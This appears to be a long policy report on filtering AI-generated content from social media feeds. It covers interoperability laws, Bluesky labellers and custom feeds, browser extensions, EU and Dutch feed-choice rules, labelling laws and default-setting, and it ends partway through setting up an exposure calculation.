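Utah's Digital Choice Act passed the state's House by 64 votes to 1 and became law in March 2025, according to Harvard's Ash Center. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418) including interoperability requirement enters into force*, the Act requires social media companies to share a user's personal data with other services through open technical standards if the user agrees. The data include the user's social graph, the record of who is connected to whom. The state was due to gain the power to enforce the Act on July 1, 2026.

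The current definitions in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) are due to be replaced on July 1, 2027, and an amending bill from the Legislature gives the same date for revised findings about why the law is needed. These changes do not necessarily delay the companies' duties by a year. No enforcement case seems to have become public by early December 2026.

The Act would help a rival network more than it would help an outside filter. A new network that banned AI-generated videos could import a person's contacts from Instagram, which would make it easier for that person to switch. But a filter that re-ranks the feed needs the strangers' videos that Instagram is about to recommend, and those are not the user's personal data.

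The European Union's Digital Markets Act has a similar gap. Since March 2024 the largest platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers, have had to let users, or companies acting for them, "freely port the data continuously and in real time". This covers data that people supply or create by using a service, such as their watch history. A filter company could use that history to estimate how much AI-generated content someone had been watching, but not to change what the platform showed them next. Hogg and colleagues add that gatekeepers have some discretion to turn away companies they consider untrustworthy. As of late 2026, no EU rule appears to require a platform to accept an outside filter on its recommended feed.

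Two American bills would have come closer. The federal ACCESS Act would have let users have an outside agent manage content moderation for them, and a New York bill would have given such agents access to feeds and recommendations. Both seemed dormant when Hogg and colleagues wrote about them in December 2024. Such a law would also face a constitutional challenge. Keller wrote in 2021 that middleware does not violate the First Amendment, but in 2024 the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms have a right to edit their own feeds. Hogg and colleagues call the matter open to debate, because a platform could argue that the law forced it to carry or advertise a service it disliked.

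Allowing outside filters is much easier to justify than forcing platforms to supply them with data. Zuckerman and Brickman recommend judging each tool by who gains and who loses from it. A filter that removes AI-generated videos only for the person who installed it, and leaves the adverts in place, would help that person and probably some human creators. The main losers would be people who make AI-generated videos, and they have no right to a particular viewer's attention. There is little reason to let a platform sue to shut down such a tool. A duty to supply data is harder to defend if it costs the platform a great deal and few people use the result. A client that also removes the adverts, as Grayjay does, takes income from every creator who shares in the revenue, including human creators whose work its users may want to see.

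## Do people use outside filters where they exist?

Bluesky, a social network for short posts similar to X, lets anyone run a filtering service or a feed for it. This removes most of the legal and technical obstacles to such services, but only a tiny share of users seem to have added a filter for AI-generated images. On larger platforms, people who want an outside filter usually have to install a browser extension.

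### How filtering works on Bluesky

Bluesky separates jobs that other platforms do together. Users' posts sit on many servers, and a relay combines them into one public stream. A labelling service, or labeller, labels posts and accounts from this stream with terms such as "spam" or "rude". Depending on the user's settings, the app hides a labelled post, covers it with a warning, or shows it with a badge. Custom feeds draw on the same stream. A feed's creator writes a rule for selecting posts, often a list of keywords, and anyone can read the feed.

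Bluesky turns on only its own labellers by default. Its moderation service is built into the app, and users can't remove it without switching to a different app. They can add other labellers, but they have to learn that labellers exist, find a suitable one and subscribe to it. They may also have to change what the app does with its labels, because each labeller sets a default action for every label it uses. If that action is "ignore", the post appears as usual with a badge, so users can subscribe to a labeller without hiding anything.

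Bluesky's built-in moderation service catches an estimated 22 percent of the harmful posts it is meant to catch. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reached this estimate in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* by checking 1,000 random posts by hand for harms such as threats and unlabelled sexual images. But the service covers everyone who uses the app. If everyone sees about the same number of harmful posts, it catches 22 times as many as a perfect outside labeller would if 1 percent of users subscribed to it. Singh and colleagues note that having to subscribe can limit the reach of outside labellers.

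None of the 12 labels that Bluesky's built-in service applied most often in 2025 was for AI-generated content, according to the company's transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). Bluesky already sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, which checks them for nudity, violence and self-harm. Hive also makes one of the AI detectors that NewsGuard tested on war photographs, so Bluesky might need little new technology to add an AI label.

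### A labeller for AI images

People who want AI images labeled on Bluesky can subscribe to the AI Imagery Labeler, an independent service. It automatically labels posts that carry AI-art hashtags, according to the guide *bluesky labels*, and its moderators review posts that users report. Its handbook says that the team does not use detection software for now.

The service therefore depends on creators to tag their work and on users to notice and report AI-generated images. It may miss a convincing image with no hashtag. Bluesky users published 235 million posts with images or other media in 2025, about 640,000 a day, so the moderators can look at only a tiny fraction of them.

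The AI Imagery Labeler is popular by the standards of Bluesky's outside services. In March 2025 it had 12,922 likes, the second most in *Bluesky labelers*, a list compiled by mary-ext (2025). The service with the most likes, 30,771, assigns users a character class from tabletop role-playing games, and they have to like it to find out which. The AI Imagery Labeler was therefore the most-liked service on the list for judging other people's posts. An AI Account Labeler, which uses GPTZero's detector to find accounts that post AI-generated text, had 14 likes.

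Bluesky had 25.94 million users at the start of 2025 and 41.41 million at the end, so at most 0.05 percent of them had liked the AI Imagery Labeler. Likes are an imperfect measure of subscriptions because people can do either without the other. Bluesky keeps subscriptions private, and although the company can work out who subscribes to what, no count seems to be public. Even if ten times as many people subscribed to the labeler as liked it, subscribers would make up at most half a percent of users.

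| Service | Evidence of use | Share of Bluesky users |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in moderation | On by default | Everyone who uses the company's app |
| Custom feeds, 2024 | 139,033 people had liked at least one | about 2.8% |
| AI Imagery Labeler, March 2025 | 12,922 likes | at most 0.05% |
| AI Account Labeler, March 2025 | 14 likes | under 0.0001% |

These shares could be misleadingly low because many registered accounts are inactive, and because people may see too few AI-generated images on Bluesky to look for a filter. Still, people who joined a network that advertises "algorithmic choice" are probably more willing than most to change their settings. About 3 percent of Bluesky's users reported something to its moderators in 2025, so many more people will act on a single annoyance than seem to have set up a filter for AI images.

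### Custom feeds

Custom feeds have attracted more people than the AI labellers have. The network study *Bluesky* (2024) found that about 2.8 percent of users (139,033 of 5 million) had liked at least one feed, close to the 3 percent of Firefox users who turned off particular AI features.

*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) has the most complete recent count of custom feeds. It covers 88,302 feeds made by 41,955 people, using data collected in January 2026. More than 39,000 of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

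Together the feeds had about 1.32 million likes, on a network where the researchers found 31.8 million active accounts. At most about 4 percent of those accounts could have liked any of the feeds, and that assumes nobody liked more than one. In the 2024 data, people who liked feeds gave about two likes each, and at that rate the 2026 share would be nearer 2 percent. Actual use may be higher, since a person can pin a feed to their home screen without liking it.

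Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 feed creators. Seven said Bluesky should do more to help people discover feeds. One complained that the app's page of feeds still showed new users the same top feeds as two years earlier. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds and how to set up their accounts, which worked but was "not a sustainable strategy".

Some creators of custom feeds connect them to labellers that screen out AI-generated images, so everyone who reads the feed gets the filter without subscribing to the labeller. Two of the art feeds in the study ban AI-generated work. One had more than 1,000 likes and the other more than 100. But these filters work only inside the custom feed, so readers still see AI-generated images in their main one.

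While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. People will evidently use an outside service when it offers something they already enjoy on other platforms. A filter is harder to promote because its benefit is that people don't see certain posts.

### Browser extensions

On platforms that don't support outside filters, a browser extension can change a page after the platform has sent it. *Weedout for YouTube* (Mandrysz, 2026) describes Weedout, an extension that costs $1.99 and works in Safari on Macs. It removes videos with YouTube's "Made with AI" badge from the home page, search results, related videos and playlists, and can skip them in the Shorts player. A "dim" mode fades the videos instead, so that users can check what the extension would have removed.

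Because Weedout relies entirely on YouTube's badge, it can't catch a video that YouTube has failed to label. It would catch at most about 63 percent of videos like those in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. It probably also misses most AI cartoons, because YouTube discloses those only in the full description, where there may be no badge.

The extension also hides any human-made video that YouTube wrongly labels, despite the promise of "no false accusations" on Weedout's website. An extension with its own classifier could find some AI-generated videos that YouTube hasn't labelled, but it would make its own mistakes and would need to classify each video before it appeared on the screen.

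A bigger limitation is that extensions don't work in phone apps. An extension can change a web page because the browser gives it access to that page. The YouTube app runs outside the browser, and phone operating systems normally prevent one app from altering another. To use an extension on a phone, a person would have to watch YouTube in a browser that supports extensions instead of in the app.

As a rough illustration, suppose someone watches YouTube in the phone app four fifths of the time and otherwise in a browser with an extension that catches 63 percent of AI-generated videos. The extension would remove about 13 percent of the AI-generated videos they would otherwise see. If YouTube built the same detection into its recommendations, it could work on every device.

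### What an extension can do once installed

The extension that re-ranks polarising posts on X gives the best evidence that outside re-ranking can affect people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested it for ten days with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

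Participants who saw fewer of these posts came to feel warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more came to feel colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case. The shift was small, but it came from ten days of reordering posts without X's cooperation.

The experiment measured what happens after people install a filter. Its participants had agreed to join a study, so their willingness to use the extension is weak evidence of how many people would look for one on their own. The study also concerned political hostility, so it doesn't show how people would respond to seeing fewer AI-generated posts.

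### Asking for a feed in plain language

Several recent systems let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. This could make filters more attractive because users wouldn't have to deal with menus and keyword lists, though most of the user studies are small.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that creates Bluesky feeds from users' written descriptions. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules, scores posts against those rules, and ranks the results by the user's priorities. In a several-week study, 15 Bluesky users found new material and filtered out unwanted posts. But curating a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it mentally tiring.

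Part of the difficulty is that people don't foresee what their descriptions leave out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a system interview people about what they wanted before it built their feeds. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones based on descriptions they had written themselves. An interview could also help people filter AI-generated content. Someone who asks for "no AI" may not have considered holiday clips with a replaced sky, and a question about them would settle which definition the filter should use. However, a filter that begins with an interview may take more work to set up.

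Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a Chrome extension for YouTube Shorts that spreads the work of setting preferences over everyday browsing. Users name subjects they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension asks whether a video fits one of their preferences, and it suggests new preferences based on what they watch. It removes unwanted videos before they appear. It also searches for wanted videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube recommends more like them.

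The team tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, mostly recruited through personal connections. Eight used the full system, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3 percent of the feed with the full system and 20.3 percent with the other version. People with the full system refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system existed.

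The two versions showed no significant difference for videos that people wanted to avoid, which for some included AI-generated ones. Both versions automatically hid videos that matched these preferences, so the result doesn't mean that the filter failed. With so few people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that continual reminders matter more for requests to see something than for requests to hide it. Someone who wants to see no AI-generated videos may never need to refine that request after settling on a definition.

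However, Compass may not be good at recognising such videos. It compares a preference with a short description of each video, based on the title, other text and three thumbnails. That should work well for topics such as video games or cooking. But a filmed cat and a generated cat can have nearly the same description, so Compass would often need a label or an AI detector to tell them apart.

These systems make it easier to turn a wish into rules, but most of the other work remains in a different form. Bonsai's users had to describe and revise a feed. Compass users answered small questions as they scrolled, and made a refinement about every 13 minutes if they completed all five half-hour sessions. They rated the system as easy to use, so many small decisions may bother people less than one long visit to a settings page. But the researchers paid each participant $80 and helped them install the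 extension during a one-hour introduction, while an ordinary user would have to find and install it alone.

Platforms can let users control their feeds in plain language without having to install anything. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that accepts typed requests, voice commands and taps on suggested reasons for disliking a post. Such requests can be more specific than "Not interested". In Meta's own tests on live traffic, the system made feeds more relevant and improved how users felt about them.

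Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) explain the technology behind Instagram's Your Algorithm control in *CLEAR*, another Meta paper. They report that the system stores each interest a user removes separately from the interests it infers from behaviour, so later watching should not silently restore a removed interest. This addresses the kind of relapse that Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok. The system can also fetch extra candidates for an interest a user adds. When the researchers switched off parts of the system in turn, removing this extra supply reduced same-day delivery by 13.7 percentage points, more than removing either of the two ranking features did. An outside extension has no access to Instagram's pool of candidates.

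A platform that builds this kind of control still decides which requests to honour. CLEAR matches posts to interests by subject, so a request for fewer AI-generated posts may fail unless Meta also feeds its AI labels into the system.

### Choosing twice

The default problem affects middleware twice, because people have to decide to use an outside filter and then choose a provider. A filter built into the platform requires one decision at most. If, for example, 3 percent of users wanted to add an outside filter and half of them gave up while comparing providers, uptake would be 1.5 percent.

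The evidence from Bluesky is much stronger that people are hard to persuade to add a filter at all than that choosing between providers deters them. The AI Imagery Labeler was far better known than its rivals, so it was the obvious choice for anyone there who wanted to hide AI-generated images. Comparing providers can't have put many people off, yet hardly anyone seems to have subscribed. People who look for a filter are also unusually motivated, so a short list of providers might not discourage them much.

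Choosing a provider would be harder in the market that supporters of middleware want. A dozen services might differ in how they define AI-generated content and in their error rates, privacy rules and prices. Users can't easily check whether a filter works, so they might pick the one with the most likes. They might also have to choose again if a service closed. By March 2025, two Bluesky labellers with more than 500 likes each, one for cryptocurrency spam and one for US politics, described themselves as inactive or offline.

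An experiment could measure how many people drop out at each decision. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that open networks let independent researchers change apps, feeds and moderation services while people use them. An independent Bluesky app could offer some new users a single AI labeller to accept or decline, show others a list of five, and leave a third group to find labellers themselves. Comparing the first group with the second would show how many people drop out when they have to choose a provider, and comparing it with the third would show how many want a filter but never look for one.

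An app could also remove both decisions by building in one AI labeller, as Bluesky did with its own moderation service. That would probably raise uptake more than any improvement to the labeller. But most people would then get the same definition of AI-generated content, and the main reason to want outside filters for such content was the freedom to choose between definitions.

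## Who chooses the default, and what does the law require?

For now, each platform decides whether to offer an AI filter and whether it starts on or off. Laws in the European Union, China and California require labels or a choice of feeds, but none of them requires a filter for AI-generated content. A legislator who wanted to require one would have to choose its default and rely on companies that may not want people to use it.

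### What platforms gain from AI-generated content

Many platforms help produce the content that a filter would hide. In spring 2025, 17 of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues surveyed offered their own generative AI tools. Fourteen had tools for making creative content, and seven had tools for businesses, such as for producing adverts. A filter makes these tools less attractive because videos made with them reach fewer people.

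Platforms funded by advertising earn from watch time, however a video was made. Michigan Public interviewed a creator whose AI videos had drawn nearly 500 million views. In the same report, the journalist Jason Koebler of 404 Media said he thought platforms were not taking a hard stand because they are invested in AI. He believes they expect most online content to be AI-generated in five years, and expect people to want it. The companies have not said this themselves.

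Companies also turn on some AI features by default. Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) covered a debate over this practice, with Meta's paused image generator for Instagram as the example. Instagram allows AI remixes of users' posts unless they opt out.

But too much AI-generated content can drive people away. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, listed new restrictions on eight platforms and concluded that the companies had overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. Snapchat, for instance, said it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. Pinterest told the news agency AFP that it had added its filter after hearing from people who wanted fewer synthetic images (*Online platforms offer filtering to fight AI slop*, The Star, 2026).

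The same article describes two small services that go further. Coda Music, with about 2,500 users, lets listeners block AI music completely from suggested playlists. Cara, a network for artists with more than a million users, uses algorithms and human moderators to filter out AI-generated work. Both attract people who want human-made work, so they lose little by filtering. A large video platform has more to lose, though how much depends on whether people would watch human-made videos for just as long.

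### Would a filter expose the labels?

*Why platforms should let users filter out AI-generated content*, a June 2026 article by Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, argued that companies that label AI-generated content should let people filter by those labels. According to AIChief's summary, *Filter AI Slop*, Weatherbed expected such filters to work badly and thought this would be useful because it would show regulators how weak the labels are. Weatherbed's argument suggests another reason for platforms not to offer them.

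Weatherbed tried two existing filters. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, defaults to "Show AI", and switching to "Suppress AI" made no notable difference. Pinterest still showed many suspicious images with every category switched off. These were one person's impressions, without a count, but they fit the labelling audits.

The argument is sound for filters advertised as hiding labelled items. A filter advertised only as showing less AI-generated content mostly avoids this test, which may be part of its appeal to a platform. Fear of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, since auditors have already published the labels' failure rates without using a filter.

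Weatherbed asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let users filter by their AI labels. TikTok and Spotify didn't reply, Google had nothing to share, and Meta offered no comment for attribution.

The companies have given reasons elsewhere for stopping short of a full filter:

- They say that aggressive labelling would catch authentic work. Meta and YouTube have both had complaints about this.
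- They treat poor quality as the problem, whatever tool produced it. This is close to Mosseri's view that ranking should follow each person's taste.
- Meta describes the issue as one of transparency. In a statement quoted by Dellinger (2026), in *Instagram Is Coming for Unlabeled AI Slop*, it said that people who see realistic content "want to know whether it was made with AI".

The first reason is a fair objection to hiding items for everyone, but a weak one against an opt-in filter, whose users can accept the risk. The third addresses a different complaint, since someone who is tired of AI-generated videos already knows that they are AI-generated. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, found that Meta's rules have shifted more broadly from removing such content to labelling it, which leaves more responsibility with users.

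Boucher, a blogger who has worked on content labelling, gives a blunter explanation. He replied to Weatherbed that users often ask for a feature for years and rarely get it unless it suits the company's business. He also thinks most people like AI-generated posts, because the AI memes he tried on Facebook drew plenty of likes and comments. Those responses show that some people enjoy such posts, but not how many others would have filtered them out, since people who scroll past leave no comment.

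### The overdraft rule

If a platform won't offer a filter, a government could order it to switch one on for everyone. Willis, a law professor, argues in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that a default set by law tends to fail when the company administering it wants people to opt out. Research on pensions suggests that most people would leave the filter on, but Willis explains that pensions may be the wrong comparison. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when workers stay in a plan, so nobody with access to the workers tries to talk them out of it.

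Her main example is a US rule on bank overdrafts that took effect in 2010. Until then, if a debit card payment exceeded the customer's balance, most banks could let it through and charge a fee. At the banks that regulators studied in 2006, the median debit overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. If the customer repaid after a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000 percent. About 14 percent of customers paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees.

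Under the new rule, banks could charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had agreed to the overdraft service. Regulators cited the pension research and expected most people to keep the default, which was no overdrafts and no fees. To protect this default, they required banks to get each customer's explicit agreement after a separate notice, and to give customers who declined the same account terms as those who agreed.

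Many customers signed up for the fees anyway. At a group of large banks, 15 percent of all accounts had done so by the end of 2010. The figure was 45 percent among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in half a year, the people the default was mainly meant to protect. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers.

Willis does not think that frequent users of overdraft coverage wanted it, because over 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. More than half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to it.

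She traces the result to how banks presented the choice. Signing up took one tick on a prepaid card or one press at a cash machine. Some banks wouldn't let customers into online banking until they had answered, and people who said no were asked again. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Confusion also contributed, as sixty percent signed up partly to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined card payments.

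Willis may be too pessimistic about the outcome. Sarin's *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019) used data from every US bank and zip code and found that the overdraft reform made consumers better off. The two findings are compatible, because if 45 percent of the most frequent overdrafters signed up, the other 55 percent stayed protected, and most of them would have paid before the rule. A default can help many people even if its effect is much smaller than in the pension results.

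### A filter the platform doesn't want

Willis lists four conditions under which a legal default is likely to fail: a company strongly opposes it, the company can reach people while they decide, the decision is confusing, and people have no clear preference. An AI filter on a video platform would probably meet the last three. The platform reaches its users every time they open the app, few people know what the filter counts as AI-generated, and many users only mildly dislike such content.

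Most of the banks' methods would be easy to copy:

| What banks did | What a platform could do |
|---|---|
| Blocked online banking until the customer answered | Block the feed until the user answers |
| Kept asking people who had said no | Ask again whenever the app opens |
| Told customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection | Tell users that they are missing videos |
| Let customers think the service prevented bounced cheques | Let users think the filter hides friends' posts |
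| Offered extra time to cover a payment to those who signed up | Keep a popular feature for the unfiltered feed |

As with overdrafts, the heaviest users might be the most likely to turn the filter off. Suppose 30 percent of users do so and account for 60 percent of the time spent on AI-generated videos. The platform could truthfully report that 70 percent of its users had kept the filter, even though it applied to only 40 percent of that viewing time.

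Some of those people would be fans of AI-generated content, and a default is working as it should when fans can easily turn the filter off. The concern is people who turn it off because they are tired of being asked. A regulator could tell the two groups apart by surveying people shortly after they turned the filter off, as the overdraft surveys did.

It is uncertain whether a platform would fight this hard. A bank collected a fee from each person who overdrew, while a platform would gain only the extra time people spent watching because AI-generated videos were back in their feeds. If human-made videos held their attention equally well, the platform would gain little from nagging them to change the setting.

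Willis describes a rule that required credit card companies to get customers' permission before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. A separate rule in effect capped the fee at $35 a month, and most companies decided that persuading people to agree wasn't worth the cost. By the same logic, a platform would have less reason to persuade users to turn off a filter if AI-generated videos earned it less money. Some platforms have already cut payments to creators for certain kinds of AI-generated content, but the platforms may still sell adverts beside the videos.

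Another of her examples is a default that depended on other companies' compliance. Microsoft announced that its next browser would by default ask websites not to track the user. Tracking companies promptly said they would ignore the request. A phone maker could likewise send every app a "less AI" signal by default, but the signal would have no effect unless apps were required to act on it.

### What Europe requires of feeds

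The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving people legal control over a feed. Under Article 27, a platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations. If it offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the feed. Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling, which means using data about the individual user.

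Neither article mentions AI-generated content or specifies which version a new user sees first. A platform can therefore start everyone on the personalised feed. It can also fill the other version with AI-generated videos, as long as it doesn't choose them by profiling the user.

Article 27 might still help people who want to use a filter that already exists. If TikTok's slider counts as a choice between versions of the feed, a control six taps away does not seem "directly and easily accessible". Nobody seems to have tested this argument, and TikTok could reply that the slider adjusts one feed and doesn't offer another.

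Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors mostly checked that the required options existed. For YouTube, they compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but did not report how much. A slider that removed one in a hundred AI-generated videos would pass the same test.

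TikTok's auditors were more candid, writing that they could not get enough evidence to tell whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other platforms passed even though their auditors faced similar difficulties. This gives auditors an incentive to leave out gaps in the evidence, since admitting one led to a worse result. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may contain better tests. They recommend auditing with simulated users, much as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok.

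The audits of Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, and both found that users could change their feed through a function that was "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025, an Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about several parts of both apps. Meta may have changed the apps after the audited period ended in June 2024, but the judges also applied a stricter test, asking whether users' choices lasted as well as whether users could find the option.

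### The Dutch ruling

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case shortly before a national election. It complained that Meta hid the feed without profiling, removed important functions for anyone who chose it, and switched people back to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to keep each person's choice and make the option easy to reach, but people who do nothing still get the personalised feed. *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) describes the result as a right for users to set a chronological feed as their default.

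Meta told the court the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them by January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4 percent of users didn't see them until at least mid-March, according to DSA Observatory. Legislators should therefore be sceptical when a platform says a new control would take a year to build.

Meta also appealed, mainly arguing that the case had not been urgent. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports that Meta lost in March. The appeal judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was still pending in July. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta argues that such questions are for the European Commission and other regulators to decide, but the Commission has not explained in detail what Article 27 requires.

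The ruling does not require Meta to offer an AI filter. If Meta offered one as a separate version of the feed, the same reasoning would bar it, at least in the Netherlands, from resetting a user's choice every time they closed the app. Such resets are one of the easiest ways to undermine a filter.

### What the labelling laws add

Other laws deal with how people learn that something is AI-generated. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a bargain in which companies remain fairly free to build AI tools if they invest in transparency. These laws could make filters more accurate, but platforms still decide whether to build them.

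| Law | Who has to act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI developers, and organisations that publish deepfakes | Machine-readable marks on AI output; disclosure of deepfakes | August 2, 2026, with a delay for marks from existing systems |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | September 1, 2025 |
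| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers of large AI systems, and later large platforms | Hidden marks and a free detection tool; later, access to provenance data | August 2, 2026, and January 1, 2027 for platforms |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Article 50 kept its original start date, but developers whose systems were already on the market got until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover people acting privately, so someone who posts one as a joke may not have to label it under this law. A platform has duties under Article 50 when it supplies a generator or publishes AI-generated content itself, but not merely because it hosts other people's videos.

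Gao and colleagues described China as the only country with nationwide rules that required labels on every kind of AI-generated content shared publicly online. Platforms there must check files for hidden labels and classify content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. The labelling measures don't require platforms to let users filter by these categories, though the categories would suit a filter well. A cautious user could hide all three, while someone worried about losing human-made work could hide only the confirmed content.

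California's law may help filters most. From January 2027, large platforms will have to check uploaded files for standard provenance data, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it. That should help filters recognise reposted videos, though not files that never had such data.

None of these laws requires a filter, so none sets its default. Legislators could require a filter that is off by default, one that asks every user to choose, or one that is on by default.

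### Requiring an opt-in filter

The mildest rule would require every large platform to offer a filter that is off by default. Judging by similar settings, perhaps 1 to 3 percent of people would turn it on. Those people would gain a good deal, particularly on YouTube and Instagram, where no such filter exists. The rule would also make Weatherbed's test possible on every platform, if it required the filter to hide labelled items rather than just show fewer of them.

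The law would need to specify where platforms put the control and require them to save the user's choice, because the Dutch case shows how a company can meet a law's wording but not its purpose. It should also require platforms to publish how many people use the filter. The European Commission was still seeking such data in August 2025, when it invited bids for research that would cover how often people use their feed options.

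In the United States, a platform could object that the government was interfering with its right to edit its own feed, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 2024. This objection is weakest when each user decides what to hide. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. It held that a sender's right to communicate stops at the mailbox of someone who doesn't want the message. The comparison isn't exact, because a platform, unlike a mailbox, is itself a kind of editor.

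### Requiring everyone to choose

Under the second rule, a platform would have to ask each user whether to filter AI-generated content, with nothing selected in advance. Apple's tracking prompt shows that a compulsory question can have a large effect. Browser choice screens, which regulators have used for longer, have had more mixed results.

From 2010, Microsoft had to show European users of Windows a screen offering a choice of browsers. The European Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the screen by that November, but downloads don't show how many people switched permanently. Microsoft then left the screen out of one version of Windows for 14 months, so about 15 million people didn't see it, and the Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013. Such a requirement is evidently easy to break, even by accident, so regulators have to keep checking that users see the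 screen.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required similar screens on phones. Mozilla reported that daily Firefox users on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France. But a browser can double its users by growing from 1 to 2 percent of the total, so most people may still have kept the browser they had. After critics said that Apple's first design favoured its own browser, Apple changed the screen so that people had to scroll through the whole list before choosing.

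These results fit the small effect that Allcott and colleagues predicted for a search-engine choice screen. More people might choose an AI filter because it has no famous competitor, but these results suggest that requiring people to choose may not be enough to overcome a strong habit.

The overdraft case also shows the risk of letting companies write the question. Banks made new customers tick one of two boxes, which turned the legal default into a forced choice. They put "yes" first and called the service "protection". A platform could similarly ask, "Do you want to see everything your favourite creators post?" A law would therefore have to set the wording, the order of the answers and how often the platform may ask again.

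The main free-expression objection to requiring platforms to ask users this question is that the government would be making a company show its users an official message. American courts accept required statements more readily when they are factual and uncontroversial. "Do you want to see less AI-generated content?" is fairly neutral, but a platform could argue that the definition of "AI-generated" is disputed. The question would also interrupt everyone, including people who don't care, though a single tap is a small burden if the platform can't ask again.

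### Requiring a filter that starts on

An opt-out filter would cover the most people at first, but it would also give a platform that disliked it the strongest reason to persuade them to turn it off. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict how the platform described the filter and how often it asked people to turn it off. Willis doubts that American law allows many such restrictions, because the First Amendment also protects commercial speech. Making the filter hard to turn off would work better, but it would give people less choice, which defeats the purpose of using a default instead of a ban.

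The free-expression objection is also strongest against a legal default, because the government would be hiding lawful work from people who never asked it to. Bob Doyle, a YouTuber who specialises in AI media, told AFP that criticism of slop is criticism of "some individual's creative expression". A legal default would give that criticism government backing.

The Supreme Court has twice rejected similar defaults. In one of the cases, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law in effect filtered mail by default and let addressees opt out. A filter for AI-generated content would not single out a political view, so a court might be more lenient.

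The second case, *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), is closer to the dispute about uptake. The Court struck down a rule that made cable companies fully scramble sexual channels or show them only late at night. Households could already ask their cable company to block a channel, and the Court considered this less restrictive, even though fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had asked. The government argued that low use proved the option ineffective. The majority answered that the public might not have seen much of a problem, and that the government could have publicised the option better.

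A platform could make the same argument against a legislator who defended an opt-out rule by pointing to low use of an opt-in filter. Results from a compulsory question would be harder to dismiss, which is a reason to try that rule first.

European judges would weigh the filter's benefits against its harm to free expression, and the Dutch ruling suggests that this balancing could count against a default set by the state. The court based its decision partly on people's freedom to choose how they gather information. Someone who wants AI-generated satire in their feed could appeal to the same freedom.

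A company that voluntarily adopts an opt-out filter, as Deezer could with its music recommendations, avoids the American constitutional problem because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

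## How far would exposure fall, and who would be protected?

Whether a filter is on or off by default affects average exposure more than how well it detects AI-generated content. But the average doesn't show who benefits, and the people who look for a filter are probably not the ones AI-generated content fools most often.

### The calculation

Multiplying uptake, recall and the share of recognised items withheld gives a rough answer, but it leaves out the items that replace the filtered ones. A fuller calculation needs four inputs:

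- *p*, the AI-generated share of the feed without a filter
- *r*, the filter's recall
- *k*, the share of recognised items that the control removes
- *u*, the share of all viewing that people do with the filter on

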